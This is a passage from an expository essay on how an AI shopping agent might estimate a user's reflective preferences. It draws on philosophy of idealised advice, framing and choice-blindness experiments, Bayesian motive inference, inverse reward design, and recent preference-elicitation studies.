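Giving one person all the relevant experience is also difficult. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* summarises four objections that Sobel made to full-information theories in 1994. He argued that people can judge some ways of living only by living them, and that living one can make a person a worse judge of another, as with the first kisses. The improved person could forget each life before living the next, so that earlier lives don't affect the experience, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel objected that someone who suddenly remembers all those lives has a very different outlook from the person who lived each one, and may not be able to judge them properly. The process might also drive them insane.

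Rosati's version of the objection is about character. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone choosing between a life spent caring about other people's feelings and one spent in "resolute obtuseness" has to decide which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normal people need to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that they would have no personality of their own from which to prefer one. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, accepts the argument the two philosophers share. He says that comparing the experiences would require occupying conflicting points of view at the same time, but occupying one excludes the other.

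Choosing a coat is much more like choosing ice cream, because a winter in coat B won't leave anyone unable to judge coat C. The objection applies better to the standing instruction, because five years of checking where everything comes from could change a person. They might come to care about labels in a way that would baffle someone who had never read one, and it isn't obvious which of these two people should judge whether the checking was worth it.

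Rosati and Sobel have received some good replies. Norlin points out that Rosati doesn't show that such an adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. He adds that her arguments don't apply to an account that requires only what a person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. *Against utilitarianism*, a survey of responses to Sobel, identifies a premise that the judge must never err, and rejects it because any moral system could fail that test. In the discussion below it, a commenter argues that nobody needs to live both lives to know that Alice, who spends her one day of life reading a good book, has a better day than Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons.

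Yudkowsky, replying to the article on Sobel, questions whether experiencing an option is always the best way to judge it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would predictably think it an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him. He would rather model how his current values judge future experiences. This keeps the addict's approval from counting, but it also limits how much someone can learn from new experiences. A user who has always thought expensive coats a waste of money might be wrong, and might find out only by wearing one.

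Sobel's remaining objections concern perspective. An improved person used to a far better existence might conclude that their ordinary self would be better off dead, because ordinary life looked so poor by comparison. A person's outlook also changes over time, so there is an improved version for each moment, and the versions may disagree. This second objection is more relevant to shopping. *Ideal Advisor Theories* answers with a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which versions of the person from different times and paths vote and trade in a parliament. Suppose the Toronto user's parliament has three members and rules out coat A because they all know it comes from Vietnam.

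| Version of the user | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about sewing jobs | B | C | D |
| Cares most about avoiding American firms | C | D | B |
| Cares most about price | D | B | C |

Two of the three members prefer B to C, two prefer C to D, and two prefer D to B. If the parliament first votes between B and C, B wins and then loses to D. If it starts with C and D, the final winner is B, and if it starts with D and B, the final winner is C. The order of the votes therefore decides which coat the agent buys, though the parliament was supposed to settle that. Trading could break the deadlock if one member cares much more than the others, but somebody would first have to decide how to compare the strength of their feelings. The article presents the parliament as a way for an AI to learn roughly what a person values, not as a definition of it. An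 imperfect answer may be good enough for that purpose, but three equally good ones give the agent little help in choosing which coat to order.

### The same facts in different forms

In Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, people bring the relevant facts to mind as vividly as possible. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the same facts can be represented in different ways, which can move a person differently. Coat B costs $120 more than coat D, which is also 63% more, $24 a year over five years, or four hours' work for someone who earns $30 an hour. A user might balk at the percentage but not at the yearly figure. More vividness doesn't help, because a vivid picture of the sewing room in Winnipeg and a vivid picture of an overdrawn bank account favor different choices.

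The best-known evidence comes from a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and participants choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In the experiment, 72% of participants chose the certain outcome when it was described as 200 people being saved, but 22% chose it when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), a project with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, and found the effect at about half its original size. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers were also susceptible to it.

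People's preferences can also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options or to price them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. One bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16, with a small loss otherwise. People often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Of 173 participants, 127 priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain away these *preference reversals* in 1979, but found that they persisted when participants played for real money. A shopper could likewise choose coat B over coat D when an agent shows them both, but name a higher price for D when it asks what each is worth to them.

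Many psychologists conclude that people often construct a preference while answering, rather than recalling one they already have. Some of the evidence for this is weaker than the reversals. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 students whether they would buy products such as wine and chocolates at a price matching the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the others. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects when they tried the same manipulation with common goods in 2012. So irrelevant numbers may not affect shoppers much, although the wording and type of question clearly can.

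*Choice blindness* is a stranger effect, in which people fail to notice that they have been given something other than what they chose. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall in a supermarket and asked shoppers which of two jams and which of two teas they preferred. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers and asked the shoppers to sample their choice again and explain it. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the two jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed at least half.

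In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked 140 people for their views on political issues, then covertly changed some of the answers to the opposite position. Participants corrected only about half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their views had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give arguments for the altered answers, and a second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

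This is a problem for the whole approach, because reflection is supposed to consist largely of giving reasons. If an agent mistakenly told the user "you chose C last time because you care about Canadian jobs", the user might agree, explain why, and care more about Canadian jobs afterwards. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that someone has reached a settled view. But participants caught half of the false answers, and those with stronger analytical skills caught more, so some attitudes are harder to change this way than others. A developer who lets an agent influence the user on purpose creates a further problem.

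### Longer deliberation

Most of these experiments last minutes, but idealised users are supposed to think for much longer. The nearest thing to a test of longer reflection is the Deliberative Poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials and a day or more of moderated small-group discussion, let them question experts, and survey them again.

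People's opinions can change a lot when they deliberate. In 2019 more than 500 registered American voters spent a long weekend discussing five issues at an event called America in One Room. The share of Republicans who wanted to require undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Fishkin and colleagues (2021) report large changes across many of the most polarised proposals, compared with a control group that did not deliberate. This is decent evidence that people's first answers can be a poor guide to their considered ones. It is weaker evidence on whether considered answers agree, because everybody attended the same event with the same briefing.

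Comparisons of small groups are more relevant. In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 2,601 group-issue pairs from 21 Deliberative Polls to see whether discussion distorts what they call "full-consideration" attitudes. These are the attitudes people would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which is nearly a definition of reflective preference. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become uniform, move towards an extreme, or adopt the views of their more advantaged members.

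Without mixed groups and balanced materials, discussion can make people more extreme. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie (2007) assembled about 60 people in Colorado, placing liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs in separate groups. After discussing climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions, the groups were mostly more extreme and further apart than before. Similarly, a user who thinks about coats for a week among garment workers will probably reach a different conclusion than they would have after a week among retail economists. The Deliberative Polls suggest that good design can remove some predictable distortions, but they don't show that two well-designed weeks of reflection would lead the same person to choose the same coat.

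### Which improvements count

A developer could try to get a single answer by fixing the procedure for reflection, for example by presenting the facts in plain prose, giving each side equal time and allowing a month to think in a calm mood. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would make any such procedure the right one. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert them too. They would now call that change brainwashing, but after reading the novel they would call it an insight. If a person's values just are whatever the right procedure produces, nobody can decide whether to include the novel by checking which result is true, because there is no independent fact to check against, as there is with the time on Enoch's watch.

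Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. One is to find a procedure that is best regardless of the person's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, since a fully informed person has nothing left to learn from the world. But facts alone don't settle a conflict between two things a person values. The Toronto user could know everything about coats B and C and still have to decide how much an American owner matters. Adding calmness, empathy or consistency to the procedure might produce a decision, but each addition is itself a value judgement. Carlsmith asks, for example, why a judgement made calmly should count for more than one made with strong emotion.

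Another way is to use the procedure the person favours, as in Rosati's suggestion that people accept certain conditions as authoritative. This seems by far the most practical option for an agent. However, people can be torn between procedures, just as they can be torn between coats. It is also unclear why a user's opinions about how to think should overrule their other opinions. If the user's favourite method of reflection implied that they should stop caring about Winnipeg, they might reasonably reject the method instead.

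The last option is to use the procedure the person would favour if improved, but that requires already knowing how to improve them. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. It is also not enough that people who have gone through a procedure approve of it, since successful brainwashing would pass that test.

Even making a user's preferences consistent involves a choice about which inconsistencies to correct. *Learning (meta-)preferences* retells a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the alternative is blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waitress says there is also cherry. Most people would endorse a rule against this, because an option you don't take shouldn't change your choice between the others. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks the same rule, since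 they would take a smaller one if the largest were gone. Suppose a user picks B over D when C is available, but D over B when it isn't. They might want this corrected if C's high price made B look like a bargain, but not if they just don't like to buy the most expensive thing in the shop.

### What an agent can do with several answers

The most cautious response is to act only where the paths of reflection agree. Carlsmith notes that a person's possible idealised selves could disagree about a lot and still all refuse to spend their lives eating bricks, which would make brick-eating a mistake for that person. An agent could estimate which coats the user would approve of on each path and keep only those approved on every path.

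| Path | Coats the user would approve of |
|---|---|
| Jobs first, then emissions | B, C |
| Emissions first, then jobs | B, C |
| Price as hours of work | B, D |
| A vivid account of the American owner's profits | A, C |

Coat B is the only coat that the first three paths have in common, so the agent has an answer. Once the fourth path is added, no coat is common to all of them. Checking more paths reduces the risk that the agent acts on an accident of presentation, but it also makes the agent less likely to find an option it can act on. The agent could require agreement among only nine paths in ten, but the result would then depend on which paths it checked, because ten versions of the jobs argument would outnumber one argument about ownership. Paths can also agree because they share a flaw, such as briefings that all leave out the same objection. This reply still works well in extreme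 cases, since the agent can safely rule out a $4,200 coat if no path leads to one.

Shemmer suggests a way to narrow the list of paths. In his example, a person's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require, and now wants the actual person to follow. He thinks the informed self can't justifiably want the actual person to do something that would be unreasonable for them. The informed self should be able, at least in principle, to justify its advice to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. So the agent can ignore a path that turns the Toronto user into an ascetic who would go without a coat, if the actual user has no reason to share that ideal. Paths to B and C would both pass, since the user could understand the case for either.

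A second reply, from a commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, is that a theory of well-being doesn't have to rank everything. On this view, when some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. Being incomparable is different from being equally good. If coats B and C were equally good for the user, taking $5 off C would make C better, so if the user still can't decide after the discount, the coats were not equally good.

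An agent with a partial ranking could buy either of two unranked coats without making a mistake, but it would need to remember its earlier choices. Suppose the user can't rank coat C against coat B at $310 or at $330. An agent that exchanged B at $310 for C, and then C for B at $330, would have made two permissible exchanges and wasted $20. A standing instruction covers many purchases, so treating every unranked choice as permissible can lead to a result the user would reject on any path of reflection.

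Carlsmith would leave the choice among paths to the person. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy who wants to fill the world with something he can't understand, while he would prefer happy puppies in the grass. He can treat that self as one adviser among many and decide how far to listen. On this view, a user who picks B after hearing the arguments for B and C is partly deciding what kind of buyer to be, rather than discovering what they wanted all along. This fits Hart's point that some aims are unsettled until a case comes up. So the agent can sensibly set out the arguments for both and let the user choose.

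The user still has to choose from options described in some way and shown in some order, so the experiments above apply to that choice as well. The agent can reduce the problem by showing the coats side by side and giving the price in more than one form, but it still has to present them somehow. The reply is also less useful for the many small purchases that people delegate because they don't want to think about them.

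Small factual corrections avoid much of this trouble. The user will find Vietnam on Coat A's label whether they read it before or after hearing about carbon emissions. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood also found that corrections worked on many kinds of people. They tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and reported in 2021 that these reduced false beliefs in all four countries, with most of the effects still detectable more than two weeks later. But correcting people's beliefs doesn't automatically change their evaluations. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2020) found that correcting claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign gave his supporters more accurate beliefs without changing how they felt about him.

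No experiment has directly compared how stable the two kinds of change are in shopping, but there is good reason to expect a difference. A person who misremembers where coat A was sewn can check the label, but they have no similar way to check how much a Canadian job should matter. If the user has said they want to protect sewing jobs, an agent can rule out coat A with some confidence that reordering or rewording the facts won't change that result. Whether that user should pay $110 more for C to avoid an American owner depends on how they weigh ownership against price. They may not have decided that yet, and different fair ways of helping them decide could lead to different coats.

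## How a system can estimate what the user would endorse

If fair ways of reflecting could lead a user to choose different coats, an agent can't just work out which one is right. It can still estimate how likely each choice is and pick a coat that does reasonably well across them. Methods for this usually start by treating the instruction "buy Canadian when you can" as evidence about what the user wants, much as a doctor treats "my chest feels tight" as evidence about an illness.

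### The instruction as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. Here the hypotheses are the user's possible motives, and the evidence is what the user said. If *m* is a motive and *u* is the utterance, then

*P*(*m* | *u*) = *P*(*u* | *m*) × *P*(*m*) ÷ *P*(*u*)

*P*(*m*) is the probability of the motive before the user speaks, and *P*(*u* | *m*) is the probability that somebody with that motive would choose those words. *P*(*u*) is the overall probability of the words, which the agent gets by adding up *P*(*u* | *m*) × *P*(*m*) over all the motives. Suppose the Toronto user has exactly one of four motives, with these invented numbers:

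| Motive | *P*(*m*) | *P*(*u* \| *m*) | Product | *P*(*m* \| *u*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting Canadian jobs | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Supporting Canadian owners | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Avoiding American firms | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Maximising Canadian content | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives the last column. Avoiding American firms starts as the most common motive but falls well behind the jobs motive, because many people who wanted to avoid American firms would have said "don't buy American". Listeners in Grice's account reason similarly when they consider what else a speaker could have said.

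*P*(*u* | *m*) is the hard part to estimate, since nobody has a record of what shoppers with each motive tend to say. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by prompting a language model to role-play a person with a particular goal and measuring how probable the user's actual words are in that role. The system, tested on a grocery-shopping assistant with simulated users, also considers a person with no specified goal. If that hypothesis fits the user's words best, the list of goals is probably missing something, and the system proposes new ones. If the user had said "buy Canadian, the sleeves are always long enough", for example, none of the four motives would make that remark likely, so the agent would have reason to add a fifth. The method depends on how well the language model imitates real shoppers.

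### Inverse reward design

Researchers first applied this idea to the people who program robots. A *reward function* is the numerical score that a designer sets an AI system to maximise, and designers often leave something out of it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat its reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assumed that designers tend to write reward functions that work well in those situations:

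*P*(*s* | *r*, *M*) ∝ exp(β × *V*)

Here *s* is the reward function the designer stated, *r* is the one that captures what they really want, and *M* is the setting they were thinking of. *V* is how well a robot pursuing *s* in *M* would do on average, as scored by *r*. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents the designer's skill. If β is zero, the designer picks at random and *s* carries no information about *r*. If β is large, the designer almost always picks a reward function that works well in *M*. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible *r*:

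*P*(*r* | *s*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*s* | *r*, *M*) × *P*(*r*)

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer called Alice who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive through lava. But a function that penalised lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so the robot should consider it just as likely to be what she meant. In simulations, robots that reasoned this way and planned for the worst plausible reward function entered lava less often than robots that took the function literally. The robots that reasoned this way did less well when they saw the terrain only through a classifier that sorted everything into grass, dirt or target.

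The Toronto user may also have had a particular setting in mind. Suppose it was a supermarket where the Canadian milk and apples came from Canadian farms and Canadian-owned companies. All four motives would have led the user to fill nearly the same basket there, so the instruction is weak evidence of what the user would think of coat B, which is sewn in Winnipeg for an American owner. Coat B is like the lava because some of the motives would lead the user to buy it and others would not.

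The user's choice of words still carries some information. A user avoiding American firms would be about as happy with the groceries an agent bought under "don't buy American" as under "buy Canadian". A user who cared about Canadian farm workers would not, because "don't buy American" allows Mexican tomatoes. So the table gives the boycotter only half the chance of saying "buy Canadian". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compare this kind of inference to Grice's. People take "some of the apples are red" to imply that some aren't, because the speaker could have said "all".

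With this method, a robot that plans for the worst avoids lava, but it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. It can only infer a reward function it has already considered possible. The model also treats designers' mistakes as random, although people make systematic ones, and the experiments used simulated designers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be important. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps their assumption and adds questions in which the designer compares reward functions.

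### Choosing a coat without knowing the motive

Once the agent has probabilities for the motives, it needs a score for how well each coat would suit each kind of user. The scores here are invented, range from 0 to 100, and already account for price.

| Motive | Probability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 0.45 | 30 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| Ownership | 0.20 | 80 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Avoiding US firms | 0.25 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
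| Canadian content | 0.10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 10 |
| **Expected value** | | **49** | **48.5** | **68.5** | **34** |

A coat's expected value is the average of its scores, weighted by the probabilities. For coat B it is 0.45 × 80 + 0.20 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.10 × 40 = 48.5. Coat C has the highest expected value by nearly 20 points, although it is the best coat only for users who care about Canadian content, the least likely motive. Its expected value is high because it is a good second choice for users who care about jobs or ownership and acceptable to those avoiding American firms. An agent that guessed the most likely motive and ignored the others would buy coat B, which is nearly worthless to one user in four. An agent that planned for the worst would also choose coat C, since its lowest score is 60 and no other coat's lowest score is above 20.

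These totals assume that ten points mean the same under every motive, which would be hard to check. Here the assumption hardly affects how B and C rank, because the jobs scores would have to count more than five times as much as the others for B to overtake C. The result is more sensitive to price. If the agent had underestimated by 20 points how much the user minds spending $420, C would fall to 48.5 and A would win by half a point.

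The table also shows how much asking is worth. If the agent knew the user's motive, it could buy the best coat for that motive, which scores 80 in every row. Learning the motive is therefore worth 80 − 68.5 = 11.5 points on average, and the agent should ask if the question would bother the user by less than 11.5 points. A yes-or-no question is worth less. "Is this mainly about avoiding American companies?" is worth 5 points, because the agent would buy D after a yes and C after a no. "Is this mainly about jobs?" is worth 4.5, even though jobs are the likelier motive, because switching from C to B after a yes gains only 10 points.

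However, the user may have all four motives at once, in those proportions. The calculation is the same, but coat C is then worth 68.5 to this user for certain, so asking which motive they have gains nothing. An agent therefore has to judge whether it is uncertain about the user's motive or the user has mixed motives before it can estimate the value of asking a question.

A system can also look for the answer elsewhere instead of asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes a test in which an agent must choose the cheapest of four suppliers that can deliver in time, without knowing the deadline. It can ask a person, search a packet of documents, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as calculating each supplier's total cost. The packet may not contain the deadline, and it always includes decoys such as outdated versions and requirements for other purchases. A shopping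 agent that searched the user's old messages would face the same difficulty, since an angry email from last February about American companies may be out of date.

### From the present motive to the reflective one

So far the agent has estimated only what the user wants now. To estimate a reflective preference, it also needs to know how motives would change under an idealisation *I*, such as learning who owns each brand. If *m*′ is the motive the user would have afterwards, then

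*P*(*m*′ | *u*, *I*) = Σ *P*(*m*′ | *m*, *I*) × *P*(*m* | *u*)

where the sum runs over the present motives *m*. The new term, *P*(*m*′ | *m*, *I*), is the probability that somebody with motive *m* would end up with motive *m*′. Suppose that half of those who care about jobs would care more about avoiding American firms once they learned that one of them owns coat B. The probability of the jobs motive falls from 0.45 to 0.225, and that of avoiding American firms rises from 0.25 to 0.475.

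| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, present motives | 49 | 48.5 | 68.5 | 34 |
| Expected value, reflective motives | 58 | 32.75 | 66.25 | 47.5 |

Coat B drops to last place, and C's lead over the next best coat shrinks from 19.5 points to 8.25. C still wins, and A would overtake it only if about 87% of the people who care about jobs changed their minds. So the agent could be very uncertain about the effects of reflection and still choose the same coat.

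That changes if the agent has already asked about the motive and the user has answered "jobs". B is the best choice by the user's present motive, with a score of 80. But if there is an even chance that the user would switch on learning about the owner, B's expected score is only 45, while C's is 65. The user's honest answer would have led the agent to the wrong coat because the user didn't know about the owner. If the agent is going to ask about the motive, it does better to mention the owner first.

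The formula also has the problem of multiple paths, so *I* has to specify how the user learns the facts as well as which facts they learn.

### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent cannot learn all this just by watching the user, however long it watches, without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. The person's behaviour is then π = *p*(*R*), and the observer has to work out both *p* and *R* from π alone.

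Any reward function can fit any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The proof takes one line, because a planner that produces π whatever the person wants is compatible with every *R*. Four explanations fit the shopper who always buys the cheapest coat:

| What the shopper wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Cheap coats | They always get what they want |
| Canadian-made coats | They give in whenever they see a low price |
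| Expensive coats | They always pick what they want least |
| Nothing in particular | They buy the cheapest coat out of habit |

This problem is more serious than Gabriel's "degeneracy". In the earlier example of the jam and the boots, more purchases could rule out some of the explanations, but here they don't help. Even an observer that can already predict everything the person will do, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, can't tell which row is right. Without further assumptions, it also can't rule out that acting on its best guess would be at least half as bad for the person as the worst possible mistake.

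Preferring simpler explanations would do little to rule out the third one, absurd as it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. By this measure, somebody who wants expensive coats and always fails to get them is about as simple as somebody who wants cheap coats and always succeeds, because a program can reverse both the wants and the choices with little extra code. Explanations like the first and fourth are among the simplest. The second is the kind a friend might give, but a full version would have to specify which biases the shopper has and how strong each one is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that this makes such explanations more complex. Their results also assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

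People judge each other's wants and weaknesses, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these beliefs. AI researchers usually assume that people choose what they want, apart from random slips. That assumption would always favour the first row over the second, since a shopper who makes the same mistake every winter isn't slipping at random. A better assumption for a shopping agent might be that people who calmly regret a habit are usually right about it. The shopper who told the agent to "buy Canadian" because they regretted their cheap coats would then belong in the second row.

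The agent can't derive a normative assumption from the user's regret, because saying "I wish I hadn't bought it" is also behaviour, and an observer has to decide whether to treat it as testimony. The idealisations that philosophers have proposed serve a similar purpose to normative assumptions, since each one specifies which of a person's responses count as errors. A developer who wants an agent to estimate reflective preferences has to choose among these idealisations, because purchase data can't determine which one to use.

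### Testing how an agent interprets a request

A user who wants to check an agent has a related problem, because they see its recommendations but not how it understood the request. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) analyses when recommendations alone reveal both the agent's interpretation and its preferences. In the model, the AI receives a menu *S*, interprets it as a possibly different menu *I*(*S*), and recommends the option it ranks highest in *I*(*S*). The paper assumes that adding options to *S* never removes any from *I*(*S*).

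Suppose the agent recommends A from a menu of A and B. It may rank A higher, or it may not have counted B as an option. The user can check by offering B alone. If the agent recommends B, it counts B as an option, so it must have considered B on the longer menu and ranked A above it. If it recommends A even though A isn't on offer, it has misread the menu, and the user can't infer from its earlier choice how it ranks B.

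Kops and Tsakas prove that the recommendations fit some interpretation of this kind and some consistent ranking exactly when they contain no cycles of a certain type. But several rankings may fit equally well, so an agent could give the right recommendation on every menu and still have different preferences from the user. To identify the ranking fully, they need the stronger assumption that the AI treats one menu as part of another only when it is. Under this assumption, menus of one item reveal the whole interpretation.

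These theorems assume that the AI gives a consistent answer to each menu and that the user already has a ranking to compare with the AI's. A user who hasn't decided between American ownership and a Winnipeg sewing room would have to reflect before running the test.

### Methods that question the user

Blair, Larson and Law (2025) have probably come closest to building a reflective model of an individual, with a system that talks to people about their values. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, they asked 21 people to define "respectful" behaviour for a computer-controlled farmer who picked apples in a simulated orchard and could stray onto other farmers' land. Each participant first commented on a few varied examples. A language model then guessed which features they were relying on, suggested others they might have missed, and asked whether those mattered. Participants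 could revise their comments before judging another example, which the system chose because its prediction of their judgement was uncertain. Another language model used the whole conversation to predict their judgements of new cases. A second study repeated the process with nine people, using dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should endanger.

After the conversation, participants judged 50 scenarios themselves. The system predicted these judgements with 68% accuracy in the orchard and 65% in the driving dilemmas, compared with 59% and 53% for a version that collected comments but had no reflective dialogue. The dialogue improved accuracy in both settings, though the driving result is uncertain because the study was so small. Some of the improvement may have come from having more of each participant's own words rather than from reflection. A small neural network trained on 30 of a participant's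 own judgements did worse than the dialogue system in the orchard, at 59%, but better in the driving dilemmas, at 79%, where the dialogue system had just six examples.

In the orchard study, seven of the 21 participants went back to revise their comments after seeing the system's suggestions, as did one of nine in the driving study. These figures are a crude measure of how often a few minutes' reflection changes somebody's view, a rate for which the coat example used an invented number. The conversations averaged about 16 and 18 minutes in the two studies, and the system used GPT-3.5, which is far less capable than current models.

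Other methods ask questions to find out what people already want. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that turns a short conversation into written rules such as "Always serve drinks cold". It searches example tasks for features the user hasn't yet expressed a view on and asks about those. If its accuracy later drops unexpectedly, it can ask again and revise the rules, but it keeps a revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions it has already handled.

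With simulated users, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83% of the time on ambiguous kitchen tasks, compared with 50% for the same language models without information about preferences. It scored only 48% at tidying household objects, up from 28%. In a study with 30 people, it scored 84% on familiar kinds of kitchen task, compared with 70% for a method that kept a transcript of the conversation instead of writing rules. On unfamiliar tasks, the gap was only two points. Nearly all participants agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately.

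Written rules would suit a shopping agent, because the user could read "prefer Canadian-sewn clothes up to $350" and correct it. But CLIPR assumes that preferences stay stable, and its safeguard could work against a user who changes their mind. If the user learned who owns coat B and asked the agent to avoid American firms from now on, the new rule would fit their earlier purchases worse than the old one, so the system might reject it as a mistake.

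*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Reflection-DPO to train a language model to ask better questions. The reflection is a step in this training, and users aren't asked to reflect. A "teacher" model that knows a simulated user's preferences shows what it would do at each stage of making breakfast. A "student" model that doesn't know those preferences proposes a question that might have helped it predict the teacher's action. If the answer would have made the student sufficiently more likely to predict that action, the question goes into the training data. The student then learns to favour these questions and the teacher's actions over its own original choices.

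| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Best untrained method that chooses when to ask | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Teacher that knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

These results are for simulated users who did not appear in training. It clearly helped to ask questions, but nine or ten is a lot for breakfast. Even the teacher satisfied only about two-thirds of the preferences, partly because it left out steps such as buttering the toast. Current agents would probably make fewer such errors, since the models tested were versions of Llama 3.1, which is now old. Still, a low score on a test like this can come from poor execution as well as from misunderstanding the user.

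Unstated requirements remain difficult for newer models in shopping tasks. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), agents search for products for simulated shoppers who leave some requirements implicit. The average accuracy of seven models was 51.8% when a task had at most one implicit requirement, 36.1% when it had two, and 27.2% when it had three or more. GPT-5.4 fell from 59.1% to 31.2% over the same range. The Toronto user's instruction leaves at least three requirements implicit.

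### Whether the agent looks up the facts

An agent can't predict how the user would react to coat B's owner unless it finds out who the owner is. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a test of whether agents collect such facts. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight language models choose between coffee products. The models had to request each piece of information, such as the price or package weight, separately. Some received a specific goal, the lowest price per unit of weight, and others received a vaguer one. The researchers also varied whether each request cost a simulated $10.

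| Goal | Chose the lowest unit price, free requests | Chose the lowest unit price, $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 94% | 83% |
| Vague | 89% | 29% |

When the goal was vague and requests for information were costly, the models often didn't check the package weight, which they needed to compare unit prices. The vague wording did little harm by itself, since the models still chose the lowest unit price 89% of the time when information was free. The harm seems to come from combining a vague instruction with a reason to stop gathering information.

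Skipping a check can be sensible, as it would be for a shopper who really had to pay $10 to learn the weight of a bag of coffee. Commercial assistants don't charge shoppers for looking things up, although each extra search takes computing time. The test also counted the lowest unit price as the right answer, regardless of what a shopper might think of the coffee. Its result is still worrying for standing instructions, which tend to be vague and to cover purchases where the relevant fact, such as who owns a brand, takes effort to find.

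### How well relatives and digital twins predict

People have long had to make similar predictions for patients who can't speak for themselves. In many countries, a relative or other *surrogate* is supposed to choose the treatment the patient would have wanted. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies of such predictions. Patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary medical scenarios, and their surrogates predicted their answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment with them.

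In a 2001 trial with 401 older patients, Peter Ditto and colleagues found that patients' written instructions didn't make surrogates' predictions significantly more accurate either, even when the surrogates discussed the instructions with the patient. Surrogates also tend to err toward what they would want themselves, as Angela Fagerlin and colleagues reported the same year. An AI agent could make a similar mistake by assuming that the user resembles the typical shopper in its training data.

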